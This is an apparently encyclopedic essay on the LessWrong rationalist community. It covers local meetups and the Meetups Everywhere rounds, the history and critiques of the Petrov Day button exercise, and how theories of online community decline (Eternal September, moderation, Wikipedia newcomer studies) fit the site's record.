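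Groups also have to survive the loss of their organisers. Michael Keenan founded the Vancouver group and ran it with three others. He and one of them then became busier, and by 2012–13 a mostly new team of five was running it, as Gaensbauer recalled in *Excessive Navel Gazing* (2014). The New York group continued after Raymond Arnold, one of its best-known members, left for California. In late 2017 it still drew 7 to 15 people a week, and its Tuesday programme in spring 2018 included decision theory and building a dragon out of wire.

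### Away from the site

In 2015, Vaniver complained that LessWrong's meetup map listed Brussels among the five meetups nearest to Austin, Texas. Brussels had announced its first meetup on LessWrong in December 2011, according to the archive that Lightcone Infrastructure now maintains. Austin also had a group, but many of its members rarely checked LessWrong, so its email list reached them much more reliably. The map therefore showed the groups that still used LessWrong and missed many that had moved elsewhere.

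This helped the groups survive the site's decline, but it made them harder for newcomers to find. North Carolina's Research Triangle group shows how independent a group can become. A clerical error left it off Alexander's worldwide list in August 2025, but its weekly and monthly meetings were going ahead anyway. Logan (2025), in *[SPECIAL] Meetups Everywhere 2025*, used the group's mailing list to explain the mistake and announce a large autumn gathering.

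### Meetups Everywhere

Much of the recruiting moved to Alexander's blog. Since 2017 he has asked volunteers to host meetings in their cities during the same few weeks, and published all the details in one post. He explained in Astral Codex Ten's *(Outdoor, Careful) Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021) that many readers are vaguely interested in a local group but don't try it until he makes a fuss about it. He made these calls for meetups once a year at the time, and now makes them twice a year.

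The table gives the available counts. From 2021 they are for planned meetings, some of which may not have happened.

| Round | Cities or meetups |
|---|---|
| Spring 2017 | 65 held |
| Autumn 2019 | 111 planned, 81 confirmed |
| 2021 | 170 planned |
| Spring 2022 | 70 planned |
| Autumn 2022 | 205 planned |
| Autumn 2024 | 171 planned |
| Spring 2025 | More than 180 planned |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 180 planned |
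| Spring 2026 | More than 180 planned |

The spring 2022 count comes from the title of a post listed in Scene Wiki's *Riga*, and the other counts since 2021 come from Alexander's announcements. The highest count is in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022), which included Baghdad and the small Cornish town of Penryn. The count in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) is only slightly higher than the one in its *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (2021).

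*SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective* (Alexander, 2019) reports that 1,476 people attended the 2019 meetups, or about 18 for each confirmed meetup. But Boston, New York and Berkeley accounted for a quarter of the total, and about 50 of the meetups had ten people or fewer. One person attended in Medellín, and nobody in Montreal. No worldwide attendance total for a later round seems to be public.

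Attendance at meetups was about 2.3 times its usual level that autumn. Much of the increase was due to Alexander, who was touring the United States. Meetups he visited had 6.1 times their usual attendance, while the rest had 1.6 times.

The number of newcomers who stayed is less clear. At the 40 meetups with usable data, the number of people who joined a mailing list averaged 77 per cent of the group's regular attendance. Alexander doubted that this meant the groups had almost doubled, and the 2017 reports support his doubt. Only two established groups recorded whether new attendees returned, and at most 17 per cent of those attendees came to the following meeting. At that rate, a group of 20 that collected 15 new names would gain two or three people.

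A few people can be enough to start a group. *Consider participating in ACX Meetups Everywhere*, which draws on interviews with many groups of rationalists, effective altruists and Alexander's readers, reports that a Meetups Everywhere round was often when a group first had enough members to continue. The Sofia group began in the 2021 round.

The new recruits were not necessarily LessWrong users. In Alexander's 2017 survey, half of his readers said they did not identify with LessWrong. One organiser feared that old LessWrong members would dominate the conversation and put newcomers off. Another thought that frequent meetings would leave only the "hardcore fans". In *Meetups Notes (Q1 2025)* (jenn, 2025), an organiser in Waterloo, Canada, treats the spring and autumn rounds as meetings that people can enjoy without knowing the community's ideas.

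Many people told Alexander they had come only because of one sentence in the announcements, which invited readers to come even if they felt awkward or thought they weren't typical. He also learned to move people away from picnic tables, where they talked only to the people next to them.

### Who does the organising

Ryan wrote in 2011 that meetups would have to rely on "hero power" until someone paid community organisers. Local organisers are still volunteers, but they now get central help. By October 2021, mingyuan had surveyed more than 500 organisers and attendees and was moving towards full-time work on meetups (mingyuan, 2021, *Meetup advice sequence intro*). Skyler, from the Boston group, took over as "Meetups Czar" in January 2023 (Scene Wiki, *Skyler*).

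A volunteer who wants to host a meetup fills in a form with a place, a time and an email address. Astral Codex Ten's *Spring Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) explains that the form also asks how keen the volunteer is, in case two people volunteer in the same city. The coordinator collects the answers in a spreadsheet, then uses one program to lay out the list for Alexander's blog and another to produce a data file of all the meetups. LessWrong's staff help to run the event, and the site's community page shows the map of meetups.

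Skyler can reimburse organisers for name tags, food and drinks. Organisers can also see how many people came in earlier years, which may help them avoid holding a meetup that few people attend. A volunteer in Bloomington, Indiana, commented on Astral Codex Ten that nobody had come to their meetup. Skyler replied that trying was the best way to find out whether a city had interested readers.

People willing to organise meetups may be scarcer than people willing to attend them. In 2019 Alexander noticed that the ratio of women to men was almost twice as high among organisers as among his readers, and that women were usually the ones who volunteered in cities without a group. He took this as a sign that many groups lacked social initiative rather than potential members.

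### The Solstice and other large gatherings

Arnold started the winter Solstice in New York in 2011. By 2017 the New York event was attracting hundreds of people from other cities every year. Arnold spoke at the 2025 ceremony in Berkeley, and Seattle held its own in December of that year.

Large gatherings can also strengthen regular meetups. *New York Less Wrong* describes a summer solstice party that drew many people who didn't usually come, after which an organiser added Saturday afternoon meetups for those who were busy during the week. European members have held a yearly Community Weekend, and organisers have held their own retreats.

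Lightcone Infrastructure has run LessOnline, a conference for bloggers and their readers, at Lighthaven since 2024. More than 600 people came in 2025, including Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz. According to Lightcone, the 360 who returned a feedback form rated it 8.5 out of 10 on average, though people who enjoyed themselves may have been more likely to reply. The first conference barely broke even. The second made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 and took the core staff about half as much work.

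### Complaints and safety

Local groups mostly deal with problems themselves. By 2011 the New York group had turned away one person, who had been drinking too much and disrupting meetings for several weeks. Members talked for several hours before deciding that the person could return if sober, but the person chose not to return.

Sexual behaviour caused more argument, and each group had to decide for itself how to handle it. Ryan had advised groups to be careful about discussing gender in front of newcomers, and his post linked to an article whose title mentioned pick-up artistry. A reader replied that groups would attract more women if rationalists stopped portraying them as silly and manipulative. In September 2012 a post asking how to deal with "creepy" behaviour at a meetup drew 776 comments, more than Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", but scored only 31.

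A central organiser can set some rules for everyone. In 2021 Alexander asked that only people vaccinated against COVID-19 attend, and recommended against holding meetups in Australia for the time being. He later warned that someone at the Salt Lake City meetup might have been infected. Venues can also exclude people, and Samin said Lightcone had excluded him.

### Whether the groups drained the forum

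In-person groups probably took some conversation away from LessWrong. Ryan thought people learned most in conversations of two or three, which nobody else could read afterwards. He also wrote that almost all of the New York group's growth came from members inviting friends, so the group no longer needed the site to find people. Some new members found LessWrong's discussions intimidating and didn't feel qualified to join in.

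Meetups probably did not start the decline in readers. The New York group began meeting weekly in April 2010 and grew quickly that autumn, but LessWrong's traffic kept rising until early 2012. Most local groups were also tiny compared with the site's audience. A more plausible cause is that a few leading writers moved to the Bay Area, since the forum depended on them far more than on ordinary readers.

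Local groups also brought people to the site. The commenter who in 2014 blamed LessWrong's decline partly on the move to the Bay Area had read it only occasionally for years. They learned much of the Sequences at meetups and started taking part online because of a local group. A few groups published their discussions. Austin's members, for example, posted long notes on the collapse of FTX in November 2022, though the notes got only three comments.

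Nobody seems to have counted how many meetup attendees go on to write for LessWrong. The known cases suggest that the forum gained some new readers and commenters from local groups but lost established authors because they could now enjoy the community in person.

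## The Petrov Day button

Petrov Day, 26 September, is the rationalist community's holiday for Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of nuclear attack was a false alarm. *Happy Stanislav Petrov Day* (Matey-Coste, 2026) describes that night at Serpukhov-15, the command centre south of Moscow for the new Oko warning satellites. A siren sounded, Petrov's screen turned red, and the system reported five missiles on their way from North Dakota, giving the warning its highest reliability rating. Much of the Soviet leadership already thought an American first strike was likely.

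Petrov reported a false alarm. This defied Soviet protocol, according to i24NEWS's *The Soviet officer who disobeyed orders and prevented nuclear war* (2026). He later explained that five missiles made little sense because he expected a real attack to be all-out. He also didn't yet fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. He was right, though nobody knows whether his superiors would have fired back if he had passed on the warning.

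Yudkowsky proposed Petrov Day in 2007, in a post that asked readers to take a minute to not destroy the world. A few years later Jim Babcock wrote a ceremony in which a group small enough to fit around a dining table reads about the history of civilisation by candlelight. Some groups added a large red button. If anyone presses it, the ceremony ends and everyone goes home without speaking. Sometimes two groups hold ceremonies at the same time, and each has a button that ends the other's.

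### Launch codes by email, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 LessWrong's staff put a red button on the site. Ben Pace emailed personal "launch codes" to 125 users he trusted, and any of them could take down the frontpage for 24 hours by entering their code, but none did. Pace's *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button, some by accident or to find out what it did, and that 18 went on to submit codes. None of the 18 had received a real code. Paul Crowley, who had received one, posted a fake code on Facebook, and two people tried it.

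Some code holders were tempted. One considered selling the use of his code to fund something worthwhile, until others talked him out of it. At least one of the 125 never had the chance to decide, because they didn't find the email in their spam folder until after the deadline.

The next year, Pace announced in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) that he had sent codes to 270 users. He had spent about five hours reading posts and comments by people he didn't know well, to judge whether they would choose to take the site down. He put the chance of losing the frontpage at 20 per cent, half his estimate for 2019.

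One of the 270, Chris Leong, asked on Facebook whether he should use his code. Someone who saw this sent him and several others a private message on LessWrong, from an account named to look like an administrator's. The sender told them that they were among 30 users chosen for a second part of the experiment, and that the site would go down unless at least five of them entered their codes within half an hour. Leong entered his about seven minutes later, which took down the frontpage about three hours into the experiment.

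The impostor had also written to Habryka and Arnold, who would have known at once that the message was false, but they were asleep. Another recipient read it more than six hours late and didn't suspect a trick either. Pace admitted that he had considered only whether people meant well, not whether they would be easy to fool. He also discovered that Leong had pressed the button in 2019 and guessed at a code, something he hadn't checked before choosing Leong.

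The trick brought the exercise closer to Petrov's situation than the staff had. Like Petrov, Leong received an urgent false message that seemed to require him to act, whereas the code holders in 2019 had no apparent reason to act.

In 2021 the EA Forum joined in. A hundred users of each site could take down the other's home page, and neither page went down. However, *Petrov Day Retrospective* (Bloom, 2021) reports that only 30 of the 100 people on LessWrong's list opened the email they were sent, compared with 70 of the 100 on the EA Forum's list.

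### What one result a year can show

If each code holder independently has a 0.25 per cent chance (one in 400) of using the code, the chance that one person refrains is 0.9975, and the chance that all n people refrain is 0.9975 to the power n.

| Year | Code holders | Chance that nobody presses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 | 73% | Intact |
| 2020 | 270 | 51% | Frontpage lost |
| 2021 | 200, on two sites | 61% | Both intact |

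On these assumptions, equally trustworthy people would keep the site up in some years and lose it in others. The actual sequence of outcomes has a probability of about 22 per cent. That probability would be 17 per cent if each person's chance of pressing were 0.1 per cent, and about 15 per cent if it were 0.5 per cent. The three results are therefore little evidence of which chance is correct, even though one is five times the other.

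After the 2019 event, a commenter mentioned the 4 or 5 per cent of people who give absurd answers in opinion polls, and found it strange that nobody had pressed the button. If each code holder had had a 4 per cent chance of pressing it, the site would have had only a 0.6 per cent chance of staying up. Pace's selection had evidently kept out most troublemakers.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Code holders argued with one another in public, all of them were warned that the staff would name anyone who pressed the button, and in 2020 an impostor sent the same lie to several people. Some code holders also never opened the email. If only the 100 people who opened it in 2021 could have acted, the chance of survival rises from 61 to 78 per cent.

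The organisers hoped to trust more people each year, and Bloom imagined being able to say that 1,000 had refrained. If each person had a 0.25 per cent chance of pressing the button, a group that size would succeed only about 8 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of success, each member's chance of pressing could be no more than about one in 9,500. The result depends on the least reliable or most easily deceived person in the group, so it provides very little evidence of how trustworthy the other 999 are.

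### Game, ritual or test

After taking down the frontpage, Leong wrote that it was "just a game" and that he had other things to do. He had no idea people took it so seriously. Habryka was disappointed because he cared about whether people could coordinate to keep the site up, and because the email had told Leong that the staff trusted him not to use the code. Another user replied that administrators don't get to decide on their own to put someone's reputation at stake in a game, but agreed that Leong could simply have done nothing.

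The same misunderstanding was more serious in 2021, because many EA Forum users had never heard of the custom. One user thought the email looked like an invitation to a murder mystery party and joked about it on Twitter. People concerned about her then warned her privately that she might lose job opportunities if she pressed the button.

Nobody had asked the recipients whether they wanted to take part, and people who disliked the event had no good way to refuse. They could ignore the email and look the same as people who supported the ritual, or use the code, which made a public protest far larger than their annoyance warranted and upset people who cared about the day.

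Fear of punishment also weakened the event as a test of trust. The staff wanted to know who would refrain from doing harm when they could get away with it, but they had set up the event so that nobody could. In *How would you run the Petrov Day game*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant said they held back purely out of self-interest.

Other critics thought the event reversed the lesson of Petrov's story. He is famous for using his own judgement when his orders and equipment pointed the other way, whereas the code holders were under pressure to leave the button alone and did so. In the replies to Bloom's retrospective, one wrote that the event showed people would "fall in line and do what they are told".

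Bloom answered that the most important fact about Petrov was that he didn't press the metaphorical button, and that the day could also honour others who held back, such as leaders during the Cuban missile crisis. This is a fair reason for a broader holiday. But Petrov's difficulty was working out whether the warning was true, and the code holders of 2019 and 2021 faced no similar problem.

The staff presented the 2019 event as practice against the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. The person who most overestimates the action's benefits is likely to go ahead, even if all the others correctly judge that it would do harm. A commenter pointed out that pressing LessWrong's button had no public benefit for anyone to overestimate, and suggested that the staff promise to donate $10,000 to charity if someone pressed it. Habryka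 thought people had been tempted anyway, but liked the idea of a smaller sum, such as $500.

People also disagreed about how much harm the button could do. Bloom estimated that running LessWrong would cost about $1 million a year at market salaries, or $2,700 a day, and assumed the site was worth at least that much. That is about 90 cents for each of the roughly 3,000 people who visited the frontpage on an average day. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the button closed only the frontpage, and readers could still open posts through direct links or on GreaterWrong. Some readers also enjoyed the 2020 outage more than they would have enjoyed an ordinary day on the site.

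Bloom took the event seriously mainly because some members of the community might one day face real decisions like Petrov's, about AI or biology. He thought rituals help people keep to their values when temptation is strong. A defender of the 2019 event likewise thought that more members would soon hold real power, and that some were already taking risky actions on their own after others had warned them not to.

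A sceptic worried that success would give people a false sense of security, since someone who leaves one kind of button alone may still press another. Nobody seems to have tested whether the practice carries over to other decisions. Testing this would be hard because few people ever face a decision like Petrov's.

Bloom accepted much of the criticism. He apologised for the wording of the 2021 email and said that if someone had pressed the button, he would have been to blame. He also admitted that people had made many of the same complaints in 2020 and that he hadn't gone back to read them. Although both sites had survived, he considered the event a failure because the organisers hadn't found 200 people who wanted to take part.

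Bloom was most concerned about the staff's authority. They had decided for everyone what the day meant and which symbolic acts were good or bad, and he now thought they had more power than they had realised. In 2017 the community had wanted someone with a clear mandate to run the site, but few people had expected that mandate to include deciding how to observe a holiday. He promised to consult users more in future.

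### The later designs

In 2022 the staff let people opt out, and 35 did. They also promised not to record who launched, and published the launch code for anyone to use. At first the button worked only for users with more than 2,300 karma. The threshold then fell by about 100 points an hour, so the site depended on more people as the day went on.

The frontpage went down after less than three hours. Habryka suspected a fault and found that the program let in anyone with exactly zero karma, because those accounts had no karma value to check. One of these users had pressed the button. The staff restored the page and carried on. A faulty update made later that night briefly took the whole site down the next morning.

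Someone pressed the button again with about two and a half hours left, when the threshold was 200 karma and 1,504 users could launch. In *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022*, Bloom suggested that users with more than 300 karma had shown restraint, since 335 of them had visited the site that day and the page had stayed up until the threshold fell below 300. But if each of them had a 0.25 per cent chance of pressing the button, there was still a 43 per cent chance that none would, so the result is weak evidence that they were unusually reliable.

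Bloom acknowledged that a high-karma user could also have waited until the threshold was low in order to hide among a larger crowd. Two other people had planned to press, but lost interest after the first launch and went to bed. The bug may therefore have kept the site up longer.

The 2023 event put nothing at risk. The staff asked recently active users which of four virtues was most important to Petrov Day, and 57 per cent of the 252 who replied chose avoiding actions that noticeably increase the chance of civilisation's destruction. The other options were resisting social pressure, reporting one's beliefs accurately, and quickly making sense of a new situation. The staff then sent respondents a second message, saying that their choice was in the minority but that they could click a link to make it the theme of the next year's event. They sent this message to the majority too, so the claim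 about being in the minority was false for most recipients.

According to *Petrov Day Retrospective 2023* (2023), 31 of the 181 people who got this offer (17 per cent) clicked. That is about 70 times the rate in the example above, which involved a similar group of users. Some clicked before reading the message properly, some took it for a joke, and Habryka said he had clicked almost by instinct. People's willingness to act alone evidently depended a great deal on what they expected to happen.

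In 2024 the staff asked for volunteers, and more than 300 users opted in. Ten of them played generals, five on each side, and any general could launch an attack alone. Two others played officers in Petrov's position. Every hour each officer saw an unreliable count of incoming missiles and had ten minutes to decide whether to report an attack. If a general launched, only people who had opted in could lose their frontpage.

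Nobody launched, and both officers reported "all clear" every time. But in his part of *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold and Pace, 2024), Pace describes how close one officer came to making a false report. An unrelated bug took the site down during one reporting period. The officer then asked a moderator to report an attack for him if the count was above a certain number, which had about a 40 per cent chance. Pace and Arnold didn't know this when they decided to disregard that period.

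This version addressed the complaint about consent and gave at least two people a judgment to make under uncertainty. It was still a game the staff had put together in about 48 hours, and one player thought LessWrong users knew the answer "don't nuke them" too well for the exercise to be hard. The EA Forum had meanwhile stopped using buttons. After 2021 its organiser wanted any future event to be voluntary, and *Petrov Day 2024* (2024) invited users to discuss which virtues Petrov had shown.

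LessWrong dropped its button in 2025. Arnold thought another game would have to be more elaborate than the last, and he knew that people had found the mixture of play and sacred ritual disorienting. He instead turned Babcock's candlelight ceremony into an animated page that anyone could read alone. In the comments on *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony*, one reader described reading it in a hotel room between working hours. Another had spent the day teaching an AI safety course in which two teams of students received false alarms and could attack each other. One team attacked, and the other didn't retaliate.

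LessWrong's staff don't seem to have announced an event for 2026. The site's index of posts, *Petrov Day*, lists none, although it also leaves out the 2025 ceremony. The index includes *A new version of the Petrov Day booklet* (2026), by a user who was about to celebrate the day for the first time. The user cut most of the material on AI research so that friends with no interest in AI risk could enjoy the ceremony. They also added the expiry of New START, the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia.

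## What theories of online communities say about LessWrong

Explanations for the decline of online communities blame them either for letting in too many people who don't share their standards or for driving newcomers away. The old LessWrong had both problems. One abuser kept coming back under new names, and ordinary users were afraid to publish in Main.

### Too many newcomers

The best-known model comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Every September, new university students got access and broke the local customs until the regulars taught them. From 1993, commercial internet providers brought in new users all year, faster than anyone could teach them. People on Usenet called this the "Eternal September". If the model is right, a community can absorb any number of newcomers as long as they arrive slowly, but a sudden surge will overwhelm its norms and drive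 out the regulars.

In September 2012, a LessWrong user posted ideas for preventing an "endless September", and in December another ran a poll on whether it was a threat. By then traffic had already been falling for months. Four years later, a user commenting on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* blamed the site's decline on an "Eternal November" of people who wanted to debate philosophy but hadn't read the Sequences. The user had almost stopped commenting because it was no longer rewarding.

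Another user agreed that telling newcomers to read the Sequences had saved everyone a lot of time. But someone replied that people who read them often found their own objection in the old comments, still unanswered, and that overusing this advice made LessWrong look like a cult. So the regulars may have been failing to teach newcomers even when there was time.

The writer David Chapman added a later stage in a 2015 essay on subcultures. In his account, a few "geeks" create something new, and "mops" (members of the public) come to enjoy it without contributing much. "Sociopaths" then arrive to make money or gain status from the crowd, and the original culture dies. LessWrong users were discussing the essay in January 2024. Chapman's account is hard to test because it depends on people's motives, but it does imply that the exploiters arrive after there is something worth taking.

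### Too little weeding

Yudkowsky had his own theory of how online communities decline within two months of opening LessWrong to ordinary users. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* compares a good forum to a garden. In his account, a fool joins and dominates the conversation because the regulars feel obliged to correct him. A second fool arrives, and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere leave first.

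Moderators could stop this early, but they hesitate because they don't want to be censors. Yudkowsky at first attributed their hesitation to naivety, but later suspected an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone become a chief. He thought moderators who wait until they are certain act far too late.

His remedy for LessWrong was to let every reader moderate by downvoting bad comments. "Use it or USENET," he wrote of the downvote. He bet that when readers want to downvote a comment for its quality but worry that they merely disagree with it, the comment is low-quality at least nine times out of ten.

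The old site was a long test of this idea, with poor results. Readers used their downvotes, but Eugine_Nier used his against people he disliked. Moderators were as reluctant to ban anyone as Yudkowsky had feared. In 2016 Alexandros, who wanted to replace the site with an aggregator, complained that Yudkowsky had left without admitting that his "well kept gardens" experiment had failed.

The failure counts against relying on voters for moderation more than against the theory itself. After 2017, paid staff did much more of the moderation, and they still used the essay to explain why. The New User's Guide and the staff's April 2023 announcement of moderation changes both link to it.

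### Who leaves first

In an earlier essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky described a different danger. If a group suffers a shock and its most sceptical members leave, the remaining members are more extreme on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. He compared this to atoms in a trap, whose average energy falls when the fastest ones escape.

For example, suppose five people hold a belief with strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the average is 6. If the person at 2 leaves, the average rises to 7. The person at 4 is now the furthest below the average and has fewer allies. Those who remain may also encourage one another and each become more extreme.

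Yudkowsky had seen something like this on a transhumanist mailing list, where a small group of social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit, and the list moved to the left. He also cited *When Prophecy Fails*, a study of a flying-saucer cult in which one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that study, which is now disputed. LessWrong users were discussing a piece called "Debunking 'When Prophecy Fails'" in November 2025.

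In this essay, Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissent and waiting until well after an expulsion seems justified before carrying it out. This is nearly the opposite of his 2009 advice. The two recommendations are compatible if moderators remove people for arguing badly and not for merely disagreeing, but a moderator who is sure of the community's beliefs will think many disagreements are badly argued. Yudkowsky suggested keeping a few "articulate trolls" because they make milder critics look reasonable. He admitted that this approach might not have worked well for him.

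The departures from LessWrong around 2013 fit "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism" better than "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". Alexander and Muehlhauser had excellent alternatives, and there is little sign that they left because they were more sceptical of the site's beliefs than other users. Nobody seems to have measured whether those who stayed became more extreme. Researchers could compare answers to the same questions in successive community surveys, but the mix of respondents also changed for other reasons, such as the 2016 effort to reach former users.

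### Groups that need a government

Shirky (2003), in *A Group is its Own Worst Enemy*, argued that the threat to a group comes from its ordinary members. Shirky, who wrote about the internet, was speaking to software developers. He borrowed his theory from the psychologist W. R. Bion, who ran group therapy in the mid-twentieth century. Bion thought his patients were unconsciously working together to defeat the treatment. They flirted, attacked outside enemies, or treated some person or idea as sacred. Shirky saw the same habits online and concluded that groups need rules to protect them from themselves.

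His main example is Communitree, a dial-up message board founded in the 1970s on open access and free speech. Boys from a high school that had modems filled it with obscenities and jokes, which the software handled as normal use. The founders had no way to stop them, or could not bring themselves to, and closed the board.

LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, is a closer parallel to LessWrong. Its administrators announced that they would handle only technical matters and leave social ones to the users, but took back control about 18 months later because the community was breaking down. After 2012, Trike similarly kept LessWrong's servers running while hardly anyone governed the site, and it took about five years for someone to take charge.

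Bion's three habits are less useful as a test because almost any group will provide examples of them. Some people treated the Sequences as beyond criticism, and members of the New York group started relationships. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about evaporative cooling found Bion's observations valuable but complained that Bion could explain any piece of evidence or its opposite.

Shirky also compared online groups to a party where everyone is bored but nobody leaves until one person gets their coat. This suggests that a few departures can set off many others even when nothing new has gone wrong. LessWrong's leading writers left within a fairly short time, but its readers left over several years, and survey turnout was still rising at the start of 2014. Perhaps the writers and readers were separate groups, each responding to departures among its own members.

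He thought real conversation works best in groups larger than a dozen and smaller than a few hundred. Even after its revival, LessWrong had about 400 people commenting in a typical week, not far above that range.

### Turning newcomers away

These theories mostly rest on anecdotes. The best measurements come from Wikipedia and suggest the opposite problem. The English edition reached 56,400 active editors in March 2007 and then began to shrink. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examines whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia was treating them worse.

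The researchers sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced Wikipedians judged whether each newcomer's first edits were in good faith, without seeing the dates. They then checked whether anyone had reverted, or undone, any of those edits, and whether the newcomer was still editing two to six months later.

| English Wikipedia | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
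|---|---|---|
| Good-faith newcomers with a reverted edit | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Good-faith newcomers who stayed | 25.6% | 11.7% |

The proportion of newcomers acting in good faith fell from 92.2 to 79.8 per cent between early 2005 and early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. A simple Eternal September therefore doesn't explain why so many good-faith newcomers left afterwards. Among these newcomers, having an edit reverted was associated with about 40 per cent lower odds of staying, after allowing for other differences.

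However, these figures come from samples of only about 80 good-faith newcomers in each half-year, so they amount to roughly ten more people reverted and a dozen fewer who stayed. Reverts in the first session also can't explain most of the fall in survival. Even if every reverted newcomer had left for good, the rise in reverts from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent would have lowered survival by only about 3 percentage points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles and later rejections may explain some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues also found that survival fell over time for reasons their other measures didn't capture.

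How editors rejected newcomers may also have mattered. Wikipedia had introduced software that let volunteers undo suspicious edits with one click. When a newcomer tried to discuss a revert, editors using the program Huggle replied 7 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent or more for editors who reverted by hand. Newcomers rejected through such tools had much lower odds of staying, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to enormous.

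Newcomers were also finding it harder to change the rules. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005, and 24 of 348 the next year. By 2011 people were proposing only 16 a year.

LessWrong's old karma rules may also have discouraged newcomers, though nobody measured this in the same way. By late 2016 the site had apparently stopped new accounts from voting. One returning user said this pressured people to post whatever most users already accepted, but thought some kind of filter might be useful.

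### The life cycle of a community

Wikipedia is so unusual that its history might not apply to other communities. In 2018, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill's *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* repeated much of the analysis on Wikia, a company that hosts wikis about games, television and other interests. The paper covered the top 1 per cent of Wikia's wikis by number of registered editors. That was 769 wikis according to Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), but 740 according to a later paper on Wikipedia, *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023).

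The average wiki grew for three to four years and then declined. As a wiki aged, its newcomers became less likely to stay, and those who had edits reverted were less likely to stay than those who didn't. The estimated effect of a revert was very close to that for all newcomers on Wikipedia, where it roughly halved the odds of staying.

The wikis started in different years but declined at similar ages, so Facebook and smartphones are unlikely to be the main cause of their decline. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, makes the same point about other communities that peaked later than English Wikipedia. This weakens the case for blaming LessWrong's decline on social media, although Facebook could still have determined where people went once they wanted to leave.

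TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about causes. Their study also covers only wikis that had attracted many editors, so it describes how successful communities age. Wikia's editors rejected far fewer newcomers than Wikipedia's. The rejection rate stayed level for most of the average wiki's life, then rose in the fourth year, about when the number of editors began to fall. The rejections could have caused the decline, or a shrinking group of regulars could have become more protective.

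In the abstract of a talk at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill attributes the decline of online communities to their becoming less open to newcomers, rather than to a shortage of people arriving. He has argued that becoming more closed may be rational. A young wiki has little to lose from a bad edit and much to gain from another editor, but an established one has more to protect.

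LessWrong's traffic began to fall about three years after the site opened, close to the Wikia average. The University of Washington (2025) says Hill's broader research found that new content declines after five to seven years. LessWrong also fits that range if its life began with Overcoming Bias in 2006, so the pattern may be too easy to fit.

### When members stop adapting

Complaints that newcomers have ruined a forum may also reflect changes in the people complaining. *No Country for Old Members* (2013), by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, examined how people's language changed while they were members of two beer-review websites. New members picked up the community's current vocabulary and helped to change it, but later they kept the words of their own generation and were slow to adopt newer ones.

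According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's summary of the research, members typically stopped adapting their language a third of the way through their time on the site, however long they stayed. Someone who stayed six years would have largely stopped after two. Both heavy and light contributors had usually reached this stage by the time they left.

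LessWrong is a good place to repeat the study, because its posts and comments are public and the community has a large vocabulary of its own. Nobody seems to have done so. If the pattern holds there, some early users would have felt increasingly out of place even if the newcomers were just as good. But finding the pattern wouldn't show that their complaints were wrong, since people can stop adapting because a community has become worse.

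### The predictions against LessWrong's record

The table compares the main models with what happened.

| Model | What should happen | 2009–2012 | 2012–2016 | After 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternal September | A surge of newcomers drives out the regulars | Many arrived, and the site grew | Writers left, but traffic was falling | Surges in 2023 and 2025 without a collapse |
| Neglected garden | Weak moderation drives out the best members | Few bans, but growth | Fits | Stricter moderation and recovery |
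| Evaporative cooling | Sceptics leave and the rest become more extreme | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Need for government | A group without enforced rules falls apart | Founder active at first | Fits | Staff in charge, and recovery |
| Chapman's sequence | Exploiters follow the crowd | Little money to take | Few people wanted to run the site | More money and influence, but motives are hard to judge |
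| Closed to newcomers | Rejection reduces the number who stay | Karma limits, but growth | Fear of posting fits | Strict screening, yet growth |
| Life cycle | Several years of growth, then decline | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

The theories of the neglected garden and the missing government fit LessWrong's history best. They account for both the decline and the recovery, and they agree with Habryka's view that LessWrong lacked someone with a mandate. But the old site was growing quickly in 2010 with few bans and the same voting system. Yudkowsky and Shirky could reply that such problems take years to cause damage, but a theory that allows any delay is difficult to refute. The recovery is also hard to interpret because the site changed its software and its management at the same time.

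LessWrong's growth after 2017 fits poorly with the theory that communities decline by shutting people out. The staff screen newcomers strictly, and Bloom's rough figures suggest that fewer newcomers kept returning than on the old site.

A community can lose most of its newcomers and still grow if enough people arrive. When membership is stable, the number of active members is roughly the number who join each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. If 100 people join each month and stay for ten months, there are about 1,000 members. If they stay only five months, 200 have to join each month to keep the total the same. LessWrong could keep its numbers up despite losing most newcomers while interest in AI kept bringing in more, but it would shrink if that interest faded.

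### Whether revivals are rare

The studies of Wikia don't show how often communities recover. Few of the wikis were more than five years old, while LessWrong was more than eight when its new site opened. A few revivals among hundreds of declines also wouldn't be visible in a curve of averages. The curve slopes downward, so recovery wasn't the normal outcome in the years covered, but some of the wikis may have recovered later.

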